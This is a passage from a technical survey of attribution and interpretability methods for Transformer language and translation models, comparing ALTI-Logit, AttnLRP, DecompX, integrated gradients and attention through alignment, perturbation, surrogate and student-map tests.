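Ferrando and colleagues also applied the logit step to encoder-decoder translation models. In each decoder layer, they measured how much every encoder vector, through cross-attention, added to the logit of the reference translation's next word. They then aligned that word with the source position that added the most. On the 508 German-English sentence pairs, the best layer of each model gave these alignment error rates (AER):

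| Score | Bilingual model | M2M |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 48.6 | 96.4 |
| Vector norms | 41.4 | – |
| Distance from the output, as in ALTI+ | 38.8 | 36.4 |
| Contribution to the logit | 26.0 | 27.3 |

This is a large improvement at the output step, and it nearly matches the 25.0 that vector norms had reached at the input step.

The logit probably helps because it is specific to one output word. In forced decoding, the model may give *has* a higher probability than the reference word, *read*. The vector lengths are the same for both words, but *gelesen* may add more to the logit of *read*, and *hat* more to the logit of *has*. As with ALTI+, the alignment test covers only the source side of a single layer.

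### AttnLRP passes relevance through the attention weights

ALTI-Logit, DecompX and the usual version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for Transformers hold the attention weights fixed. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) removed this restriction.

Relevance is hard to propagate through attention because attention multiplies a weight by a value, and both depend on the input. Suppose the weight is 0.25, one entry of the value vector is 4, and their product of 1 has a relevance of 1. If the weights are treated as fixed, the value receives all the relevance. AttnLRP gives half to each. Equal shares are reasonable here because setting either factor to zero would make the product zero.

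The attention weight's half of the relevance then passes back through the softmax to the query and the key, with input × gradient as the softmax rule. A token that matters because it redirects attention can therefore receive credit. However, this step doesn't conserve relevance. If all the scores entering a softmax are 0, the weights are equal and positive, but input × gradient is 0 for every score, so the relevance is lost. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares this loss to the relevance that a constant offset absorbs in a linear layer.

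That paper, by Arras, Puri and colleagues, also simplifies the computation. For a product $z_a z_b$, they split the result in two and tell the software to treat one half as a constant:

$$\hat{z} = \tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b + \left[\tfrac{1}{2} z_a z_b\right]_{\text{constant}}$$

The output stays the same, but the gradient with respect to each factor is halved, so ordinary input × gradient produces AttnLRP's equal shares. With similar changes to the other non-linear steps, one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute the attributions. This method ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original software on BERT-base, and about 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama-3.2-1B.

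Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than existing methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision Transformers. Later work on LRP includes *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which applies it to the graph of operations that standard software records while a model runs, with the aim of supporting any architecture.

### No method leads on every model

ALTI-Logit and LRP had each beaten other methods, but Arras and colleagues were the first to compare the two, in 2025. They tested subject-verb agreement in about 29,000 natural sentences, using each method to explain the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb.

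While preparing the data, they found a mistake in the earlier test by Ferrando and colleagues, which always treated the first subject in the sentence as the decisive one, even when the verb belonged to another subject. With corrected labels, ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank for GPT-2 Small was 0.81 instead of about 0.60. Some of this increase may come from other changes to the data, because random scores also do better on the new sentences (0.36, up from 0.25 to 0.33).

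Arras and colleagues adapted ALTI-Logit to Llama but not to BERT, where normalization follows each block and the simple sum no longer holds. The mean reciprocal ranks were:

| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP with fixed attention | 0.637 | 0.521 | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
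| AttnLRP | 0.705 | 0.580 | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Gradient size | 0.718 | 0.551 | 0.551 | 0.546 | 0.366 | 0.311 |
| Input × gradient | 0.316 | 0.249 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.407 | 0.413 |
| Random | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit performs best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models, each by a wide margin. On BERT-base, gradient size performs slightly better than AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues couldn't explain why ALTI-Logit beats AttnLRP on GPT-2 but not on Llama, since the models have similar components.

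Their example sentences suggest a partial reason. In Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the subject but also to the marker that begins every text, which can push the subject into second place. AttnLRP's scores were more concentrated on the subject. BERT's separators and the end-of-sentence token in translation models had already caused problems for attention-based scores, and the marker at the start of the text may cause a similar one here. Nobody has checked whether excluding the marker would close the gap.

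Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject had a positive score and all other words had a zero or negative one. Most methods did worse than chance. But this grammatical rule is too narrow a standard for the signs of the scores, because other words can also help a model choose the right verb form, so the result doesn't mean the methods are wrong. The comparison leaves out DecompX, Value Zeroing and integrated gradients, and it doesn't test whether removing the top-ranked words changes the prediction.

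### Shortening prompts

Attribution scores can also be used to shorten prompts for large language models, which usually cost more to run with longer input. In *FRUGALPROMPT*, Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues (2025) applied GlobEnc or DecompX to a small BERT encoder to score every token, then kept the top 80, 60 or 50% in their original order. For example, *The movie was good, and I liked it very much* might become *movie good liked much*.

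The experiments covered five models (two versions of Llama-3, GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini), with 1,000 examples per dataset. With 80% of the tokens, GlobEnc nearly preserved accuracy on sentiment and question answering. With half the tokens, sentiment accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.2 points for GlobEnc and by 8 to 33 points for DecompX. Accuracy fell most on mathematical problems, where keeping half the tokens lowered the share of correct solutions by 43 to 69 points, depending on the model and the method.

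The controls make these results harder to interpret. The table gives the sentiment accuracy of o3-mini, which was about 0.96 with the full text:

| Tokens kept | GlobEnc | DecompX |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.932 | 0.641 |
| Random half | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Bottom half | 0.626 | 0.696 |

The half of the tokens that DecompX ranked highest was worse than a random half, and even worse than the half it ranked lowest. On mathematical problems, its scores were useful. With 80% of the tokens, o3-mini solved 85% of the problems when DecompX selected the tokens and 38% when they were selected at random. DecompX also did better than GlobEnc on these problems.

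DecompX had clearly beaten GlobEnc in deletion tests on BERT, but those tests measured which words BERT relied on. In Raiyan and colleagues' experiment, BERT supplies the scores and another model processes the text. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the two models depend on the same words. The experiment therefore tests whether the scores are useful, and poor results don't show that DecompX is unfaithful to BERT.

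Raiyan and colleagues suspect that the models did well with random tokens because they had seen some of the test questions in training, but they also mention robustness to missing words and general knowledge as possible causes. Their cost estimates include the price of input tokens but not the computation needed to score them.

### Source and translation in one sequence

A decoder-only language model can translate if its prompt contains an instruction and the source sentence. For example, given the prompt *German: Sie hat das Buch gelesen. English:*, the model writes *She read the book*. The German words and the English prefix belong to one sequence and pass through the same layers, which changes attribution in several ways.

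The arithmetic becomes simpler. Without cross-attention, the two-term formula of ALTI+ reduces to one product of matrices, and the source contribution to the token predicted at position $t$ is a sum over the source columns:

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_{s \in \text{source}} \left(C^L C^{L-1} \cdots C^1\right)_{t,s}$$

The prompt also contains an instruction and labels, however, so the source and prefix no longer account for the whole contribution. Suppose a two-layer model reads only *Buch* and a label, *English:*, and predicts *book* from the label's position. In the first layer, 30% of the vector at that position comes from *Buch* and 70% from the label. In the second, 20% comes from *Buch* and 80% from the first layer's vector at the label's position. The share of *Buch* is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the label has the other 56%. No English has been written yet, so the source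 contribution is 44% of the whole sequence but 100% of the source and prefix together. Comparing this model with an encoder-decoder model would require choosing one definition first.

Using the top layer alone would give *Buch* a score of only 20%. The label *English* comes after the source sentence and can receive information from all of it, so reading scores by position would attribute part of the German sentence's influence to the label.

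The order of the source words matters too. In an encoder, the vector for *hat* can include information from *gelesen*, which comes later in the sentence. In a decoder-only model, the usual mask hides later words, so the model has to combine the two at the position of *gelesen* or after it. Rollout's bias towards early tokens in a decoder would also favour the source sentence over the translation, because the source comes first.

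ALTI-Logit and AttnLRP both run on decoder-only models and can explain a chosen output word. But their signed scores would be as hard to convert into a percentage contribution from the source as DecompX's. ALTI-Logit also would not assign the feed-forward networks' contributions to either the source or the prefix.

The two main experiments leave open how well these methods would work for translation with decoder-only language models. Ferrando and colleagues tested translation only with encoder-decoder models, and Arras and colleagues tested GPT-2 and Llama only on verb agreement. The ranking of the methods reversed between GPT-2 and Llama on the same sentences, so a good result on one language model is not enough reason to trust a method on another, let alone on a different task.

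## 2019–2026: testing explanations of translation without word alignments

Human word alignments can't show whether an attribution is faithful, because a translation model may usefully rely on words that no annotator would link. In one example from the European Parliament, the English reference begins *Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen*. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that *gentlemen* depended heavily on the English word *ladies*, as expected in a set phrase. The alignment error rate (AER) doesn't measure this dependence, because it only checks which German word a method links to *gentlemen*.

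Such cases are common. In the layer with the best alignments, 60.6% of the errors at the output step were links to the end-of-sentence token or the final punctuation mark. Ferrando and Costa-jussà interpret these links as a sign that the model is relying on the target prefix.

Word alignments also don't help evaluate explanations of mistranslations, because annotators only link the words of correct translations. Several groups have therefore designed tests that don't need human-annotated alignments.

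### Damaging the source sentence

In *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, He, Tu and colleagues (2019) damaged the source words an attribution method ranked highest, translated the sentence again and measured how far BLEU fell. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human reference, so a larger fall means the words the method ranked highest had more influence on the translation.

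They ranked the source words with integrated gradients, using 300 steps from a baseline of zero embeddings. Each source word's score was the sum of its contributions to all the output words. For example, if *Buch* contributes 0.6 to *book*, 0.2 to *the* and −0.1 to *read*, its score is 0.7. They compared this ranking with last-layer attention, word frequency, and random selections of either content words (such as nouns and verbs) or any words.

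They damaged words by deleting them, setting their embeddings to zero, or replacing them with other words of the same part of speech. For a Chinese-English Transformer, BLEU fell the most under all three methods when the damaged words were those that integrated gradients ranked highest. Damaging the top five of these words lowered BLEU by more than 4 points more than damaging five random words, and by about 1 point more than damaging the five words that attention ranked highest. Damaging content words or frequent words lowered BLEU only slightly more than damaging random ones.

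Integrated gradients also beat attention in a recurrent Chinese-English system and in Transformers for five other translation directions between English and Chinese, French or Japanese.

He et al. also tried erasure, which removes each word separately and ranks the words by how much BLEU falls. Erasure did better than integrated gradients when the test damaged one word, but worse when it damaged two or more. Removing words one at a time can miss words that matter jointly. Modarressi et al. later criticized tests of Value Zeroing for the same weakness.

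He and colleagues also tested the methods on translation errors. In 500 sentences, annotators marked 553 Chinese words that a Transformer had failed to translate properly. These words should have low importance scores because they contributed little to the output. Flagging the 15% of words with the lowest scores gave an F1 score of 0.342 for integrated gradients, 0.192 for erasure and 0.119 for attention. These F1 scores are too low for reliable error detection, but the ranking agrees with the BLEU test.

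The importance scores also show why alignments are a poor standard. In English-Japanese translation, punctuation's share of the total importance was 25% higher than its share of the words, and prepositions' share was 17% higher. He et al. suspect that punctuation marks off groups of words, which helps the model reorder them for Japanese. A model could use a comma this way without translating it as any particular word.

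The test may favour integrated gradients, because the method starts from zero embeddings and one of the three kinds of damage sets embeddings to zero. But integrated gradients also did best with the other two kinds of damage.

A more serious limit is that adding up the contributions hides which translated word each one belongs to. Suppose a method wrongly credits *Buch* for *read* and *gelesen* for *book*. Swapping those two columns of scores corrects the attributions, but each German word's total and the fall in BLEU stay the same. The test can therefore show which source words matter for a sentence, but not whether a method explains individual words of the translation.

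### Training a second model on the top words

*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* tests explanations of individual predictions. At each step, an attribution method picks the *k* most important source words and the *k* most important prefix words. A new model, the surrogate, learns to predict the translation model's chosen word from these words alone. If the method picked the words that mattered, the surrogate should predict well on new sentences.

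The researchers measured the surrogate's success by perplexity, which is lower when the surrogate gives the right words higher probabilities. If it gives three right words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

They compared attention, gradient size, input × gradient and prediction difference, which sets a word's embedding to zero and records the fall in the predicted word's probability. The table gives the perplexity with one source word and one prefix word, followed by the AER, for three Transformers. IWSLT has 237,000 Chinese-English sentence pairs, and the WMT datasets have millions.

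| Method | IWSLT Chinese-English | WMT Chinese-English | WMT German-English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction difference | 10.8 / 50.6 | 7.7 / 32.7 | 5.4 / 34.1 |
| Gradient size | 19.0 / 52.9 | 16.5 / 49.3 | 15.1 / 48.1 |
| Attention | 30.8 / 55.0 | 27.3 / 42.1 | 17.0 / 48.7 |
| Input × gradient | 180.9 / 79.2 | 263.5 / 79.2 | 197.4 / 73.5 |

Prediction difference has the best word alignment and the best surrogate perplexity in every test. The two measures rank attention and gradient size differently on WMT Chinese-English, where attention aligns words better but gives the surrogate less useful words. The methods ranked in the same order by perplexity on all six datasets and, on IWSLT German-English, for larger values of *k*.

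The poor result for input × gradient applies only to the basic version, which lacks the smoothing that Ding and colleagues had found it needs in Transformers.

It is less clear that a low perplexity means a faithful attribution, because the surrogate learns its own way of using the words. Suppose the translation model produced *book* mainly because of *She read the*. A method that picks *Buch* would still do well, because any model can learn to translate *Buch* as *book*. A method can therefore score well by picking words that are informative about the prediction, whether or not the translation model used them.

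To avoid this problem, the researchers also ran the translation model itself on the selected words. But the model had never seen such fragments in training, and perplexities rose into the hundreds or thousands on most datasets. The order of the methods also became less stable. It stayed the same in 53% to 75% of random samples from the IWSLT Chinese-English test data, depending on sample size, compared with at least 97% with the surrogates. In this version, attention overtook gradient size on two of the three WMT datasets. Prediction difference still came first, so its lead is better supported than the order of the methods below it.

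Prediction difference may have an unfair advantage over attention. It measures effects on the word the model chose, so the words it selects can reveal that choice. If it selects *hat* when the model writes *has* and *gelesen* when the model writes *read*, the surrogate can learn to predict the output word from the selection. Attention weights don't depend on the output word being explained. However, using the chosen word isn't enough to ensure a good score, since input × gradient also uses it and came last.

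### Changing the attention weights

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, asked whether a translation model would make the same prediction with different attention weights. They based a score on this question in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2021). Their models were LSTMs with a single attention head, so they did not have to combine attention across heads.

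For each output word, they changed the weights in three ways and checked whether the model produced a different word. The score is the share of words that changed every time. The results for German-English were:

| Change to the attention weights | Content words | Function words |
|---|---|---|
| Set the highest weight to zero | 81% | 45% |
| Make all weights equal | 90% | 48% |
| Shuffle the weights, several times if necessary | 93% | 64% |
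| All three | 76% | 32% |

For Czech-English, the combined scores were 78% and 33%. In one example, the model attended to *sto* ("hundred") when it produced *century*, but still produced *century* after losing all attention to *sto*.

Moradi and colleagues attribute the low scores for function words to the decoder, which can often predict words like *the* from the prefix. The score therefore partly measures how much a model needs the source sentence. If the prefix alone determines *the*, changing the attention weights will not alter the output, even if the weights accurately reflect what little information came from the source.

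They then fine-tuned the models with an extra penalty for giving the original word a high probability when the attention weights were changed. For German-English, the combined score rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words. Translation quality also improved slightly, from 24.85 to 25.21 BLEU. The attention weights became a better explanation because fine-tuning made the model depend on them more, so this method can't explain an existing model without changing it.

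They also trained a model to concentrate its attention on fewer words. This halved the entropy of the attention weights but left the combined scores at 76% and 33%. The sharper attention maps were no more faithful in this experiment, though they may be easier to read.

### Attribution maps as hints for a student

Nourbakhsh and colleagues compared eight attribution methods, more than any of the other three groups. They computed attributions from a trained model, the teacher, and built them into the attention of an untrained model, the student. They reasoned that if a method captures how the teacher connects its input and output, the method's scores should help the student translate.

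The teachers were Marian-MT models, which have about 74 million parameters, and mBART, a multilingual model with 610 million. The students had the same design as Marian-MT, and each was trained on only 220,000 sentence pairs to translate German, French or Arabic into English.

The teacher processed each source sentence with its human translation, and the attribution method produced a map with one score for each pair of source and target tokens. Nourbakhsh and colleagues rescaled each target token's scores to run from 0 to 1. In both training and testing, the student received the source sentence and the map and had to produce the translation.

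The table gives BLEU and then chrF, a similar score based on sequences of characters, for maps from Marian-MT. In these experiments the student multiplied the attention scores in its encoder by the map, which usually worked best:

| Method | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 / 49.3 | 27.0 / 53.0 | 40.7 / 66.1 |
| Attention | 45.8 / 62.6 | 55.8 / 70.5 | 66.4 / 79.5 |
| Value Zeroing | 45.8 / 62.3 | 54.1 / 69.1 | 68.7 / 81.0 |
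| Layer gradient × activation | 37.7 / 57.2 | 42.1 / 61.9 | 57.5 / 74.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 / 55.5 | 40.1 / 60.4 | 54.2 / 72.4 |
| DeepLIFT | 34.2 / 54.7 | 37.7 / 58.9 | 54.2 / 72.5 |
| Gradient size | 33.8 / 54.4 | 37.9 / 59.1 | 54.2 / 72.5 |
| Input × gradient | 33.7 / 54.3 | 37.6 / 58.9 | 54.1 / 72.5 |
| GradientSHAP | 29.1 / 51.1 | 33.5 / 56.2 | 48.1 / 68.9 |

Three of these methods have not appeared earlier in this report. Layer gradient × activation applies input × gradient to the vectors of a hidden layer, here the last layer of the encoder. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the real input and a reference input back through the network. GradientSHAP averages gradients at random points between noisy copies of the input and random baselines.

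With maps from mBART, Value Zeroing had the highest BLEU scores for all three languages (51.4, 63.0 and 74.4), and attention had the second highest (39.0, 59.7 and 73.4).

Human translations differ from those the teacher would produce, so a second experiment used the teacher's own translations, both to compute the maps and as the student's target. This is closer to a test of faithfulness, and the methods ranked in a similar order to the first experiment. For German, BLEU was 54.6 without a map, 75.4 with attention, 74.2 with Value Zeroing, 70.0 with layer gradient × activation and 67.3 with integrated gradients.

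### Four ways to insert a map

The student can combine its own attention scores with the map by adding, multiplying or averaging them, or it can replace its scores with the map. This happens before the softmax turns the scores into attention weights. Suppose the student's scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and −1, and the map's values are 1, 0.5 and 0:

| Operation | New scores | Attention weights |
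|---|---|---|
| No map | 2, 0, −1 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Add | 3, 0.5, −1 | 0.91, 0.07, 0.02 |
| Multiply | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 |
| Average | 1.5, 0.25, −0.5 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 |
| Replace | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |

Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe multiplication as a gate that suppresses tokens with map values near 0. In this example, however, it raises the third token's weight from 0.04 to 0.11, because a score of 0 still gives a nonzero weight.

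But the student learns with the map in place and can adjust its scores. If it raises all three to 10, multiplication gives 10, 5 and 0, and the first token receives over 99% of the attention. Addition can change a score by at most 1. Averaging has an even weaker effect, because if the student doubles its scores, averaging gives the same result as adding half the map. This may explain why multiplication usually did best and averaging usually worst.

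The ranking of methods also depends on the operation. mBART's attention maps give the last source token the highest value at nearly every step, which leaves little contrast among the other tokens. For German, multiplication with these maps raised BLEU from 26.1 to 39.0, while the other three operations lowered it to between 24.2 and 25.0. With addition, mBART's attention ranked sixth or seventh of the eight methods, depending on the language. Value Zeroing ranked first with all four operations.

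### Maps that contain the answer

The students' scores are suspiciously high. The French-English student reached a BLEU score of 63.0 against human translations with maps from mBART, compared with 27.1 without a map. The maps can't have produced all of that improvement by explaining the teacher well, because even a perfect copy of the teacher would often word its translations differently from the human translator.

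The maps can reveal the human translation because the teacher received it as input. Each map has one column per target token, so it shows the translation's length. The pattern of high scores also suggests the order in which the source words are translated. Each column depends on the preceding reference words, and the accurate alignments at the input step suggest that it depends especially on the word the decoder has just received.

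One of the paper's examples shows the leak clearly. The German sentence *Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre* has the reference translation *I thought that would be the end of it*. Without a map, the student produced *I thought it was finished*, and the Marian-MT teacher produced *I thought it was over*. With mBART's attention map for the reference, the student produced *I thought it would be the end of it*. The German doesn't require the wording *the end of it*, so it probably came from the map.

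Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that the student receives information about the answer. They call this an oracle setting and treat the scores as relative indicators of explanation quality, not as ordinary translation results. Comparing methods would be fair if every map leaked the same amount of this information, but there is no reason to expect that. A method could rank higher because its maps reveal more of the reference, even if they represent the teacher's computation less accurately.

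Using the teacher's own translations doesn't solve this problem, because the maps then leak the teacher's output, which the student has to predict.

They also tried maps of random numbers, which lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, and nearly diagonal maps, which lowered it by 3 to 4. So the student needs meaningful maps, but these controls can't rule out a leak because they contain no information about the particular translation. A better control would use maps that describe the translation but not the teacher, such as links from a statistical alignment tool. If those helped as much as attention, the test would be measuring alignment rather than faithfulness.

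### Encoder and cross-attention

All the gains so far came from maps inserted into the student's encoder. This is a strange place for them, because the encoder relates source tokens to one another, while the maps relate source tokens to target tokens. Cross-attention would be the natural place, but there the maps rarely helped and often did harm. These are the BLEU scores with Marian-MT maps and multiplication:

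| Method | German | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 25.8 | 27.0 | 40.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.5 | 31.7 | 29.6 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 28.6 | 29.1 | 26.5 |
| Value Zeroing | 24.7 | 26.3 | 42.9 |
| Attention | 25.6 | 19.9 | 26.3 |

For German and French, the order is nearly the reverse of that in the encoder. Integrated gradients help a little, but attention and Value Zeroing don't help at all.

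Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps confuse the student when its translation departs from the reference. If the student writes *She has* where the reference has *She read*, every later column of the map belongs to the wrong word. They also suggest that maps work in the encoder because it processes the whole sentence at once, which makes information about the future translation available everywhere. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the encoder experiments benefit from the leak.

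### Maps that suit a Transformer

The ranking may also favour maps that resemble attention. In the encoder experiments, the scores for the two best methods come from attention layers, averaged over all layers of the teacher. The scores for the gradient methods, except layer gradient × activation, come from the embeddings. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also reduced each token's gradient-based vector to its length, which removes the sign that integrated gradients and input × gradient normally provide.

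The choice of layer alone makes a clear difference. Layer gradient × activation applies the same formula as input × gradient, but at the encoder's last layer, and it raises BLEU by 3 to 5 points more with Marian-MT maps. But each vector in that layer is a mixture of words. Ferrando and colleagues had estimated that only 41% of it comes from the token at its own position, so the maps that raise BLEU more are arguably less accurate about the input tokens. Nobody tested integrated gradients at the same layer.

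To find out why some maps help more than others, Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the Attributor, to reproduce them. It takes a source sentence and its translation and predicts the attribution map. One measure of its accuracy is the fraction of the three highest-scoring source tokens for each target token that are also in its predicted top three. If the real top three are *Buch*, *das* and *gelesen*, and the Attributor predicts *Buch*, *das* and *hat*, the overlap is 2/3.

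The methods with the highest overlap also helped the student most, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97. Each correlation compares only eight methods, but the pattern held for all three languages and all four operations. The Attributor's fit to the whole distribution of scores predicted the gains poorly. For example, Value Zeroing's maps were hard to match overall but helped the student a great deal.

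Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the student benefits from maps that a Transformer can imitate. This weakens the case that the ranking measures faithfulness. The Attributor has no access to the teacher's parameters or internal computation, so a map it reproduces well may describe general connections between the two sentences instead of anything specific to the teacher. The Attributor also forms its maps from cross-attention scores, which should make attention-like maps easier to learn.

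The three best methods also produced more concentrated (lower-entropy) maps. Such maps may be easier for a student to use, but Moradi and colleagues' experiment suggests that concentration alone doesn't make attention more faithful.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also acknowledge that their paper covers only translation and that its ways of extracting and combining the scores are coarse. They left out LIME and similar methods because computing them at this scale would take too long. They also left out the decoder's attributions to its own prefix.

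### How far the tests agree

Integrated gradients clearly beat attention in the experiments by He and colleagues, but the result was reversed in the main experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. The two groups extracted the scores differently. Nourbakhsh and colleagues averaged attention over all layers and dropped the signs of the gradients, whereas He and colleagues took attention from the last layer and kept the signs.

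Damaging the source sentence gives better evidence about faithfulness than training a student does, because it tests the model we want to explain rather than whether a different model can use the scores. However, the damage test covers only whole sentences and only the source side.

None of the four groups tested vector norms, ALTI+ or DecompX. He and colleagues' study appeared before all three methods, *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation* appeared in the same year as vector norms, and Moradi and colleagues studied only attention weights. Nourbakhsh and colleagues could have included all three, but they only cite norms and ALTI+ as related work and don't mention DecompX. Value Zeroing's success is weak evidence about how these methods would perform, because its ranking against them had already varied by task in tests on classifiers and grammar.

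The tests also don't assess how a method divides a prediction between the source and the prefix, which is the main purpose of ALTI+. Three of them score only source words, and the surrogate test always takes the same number of words from each side. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's noise test suits this question better. They added random noise to the embeddings of either the source or the prefix, scaled to 1% of each embedding's length, and measured how much the probability of the next word varied. If ALTI+ correctly attributes a word mostly to the prefix, noise in the prefix should usually disturb the word's probability more than noise in the source.
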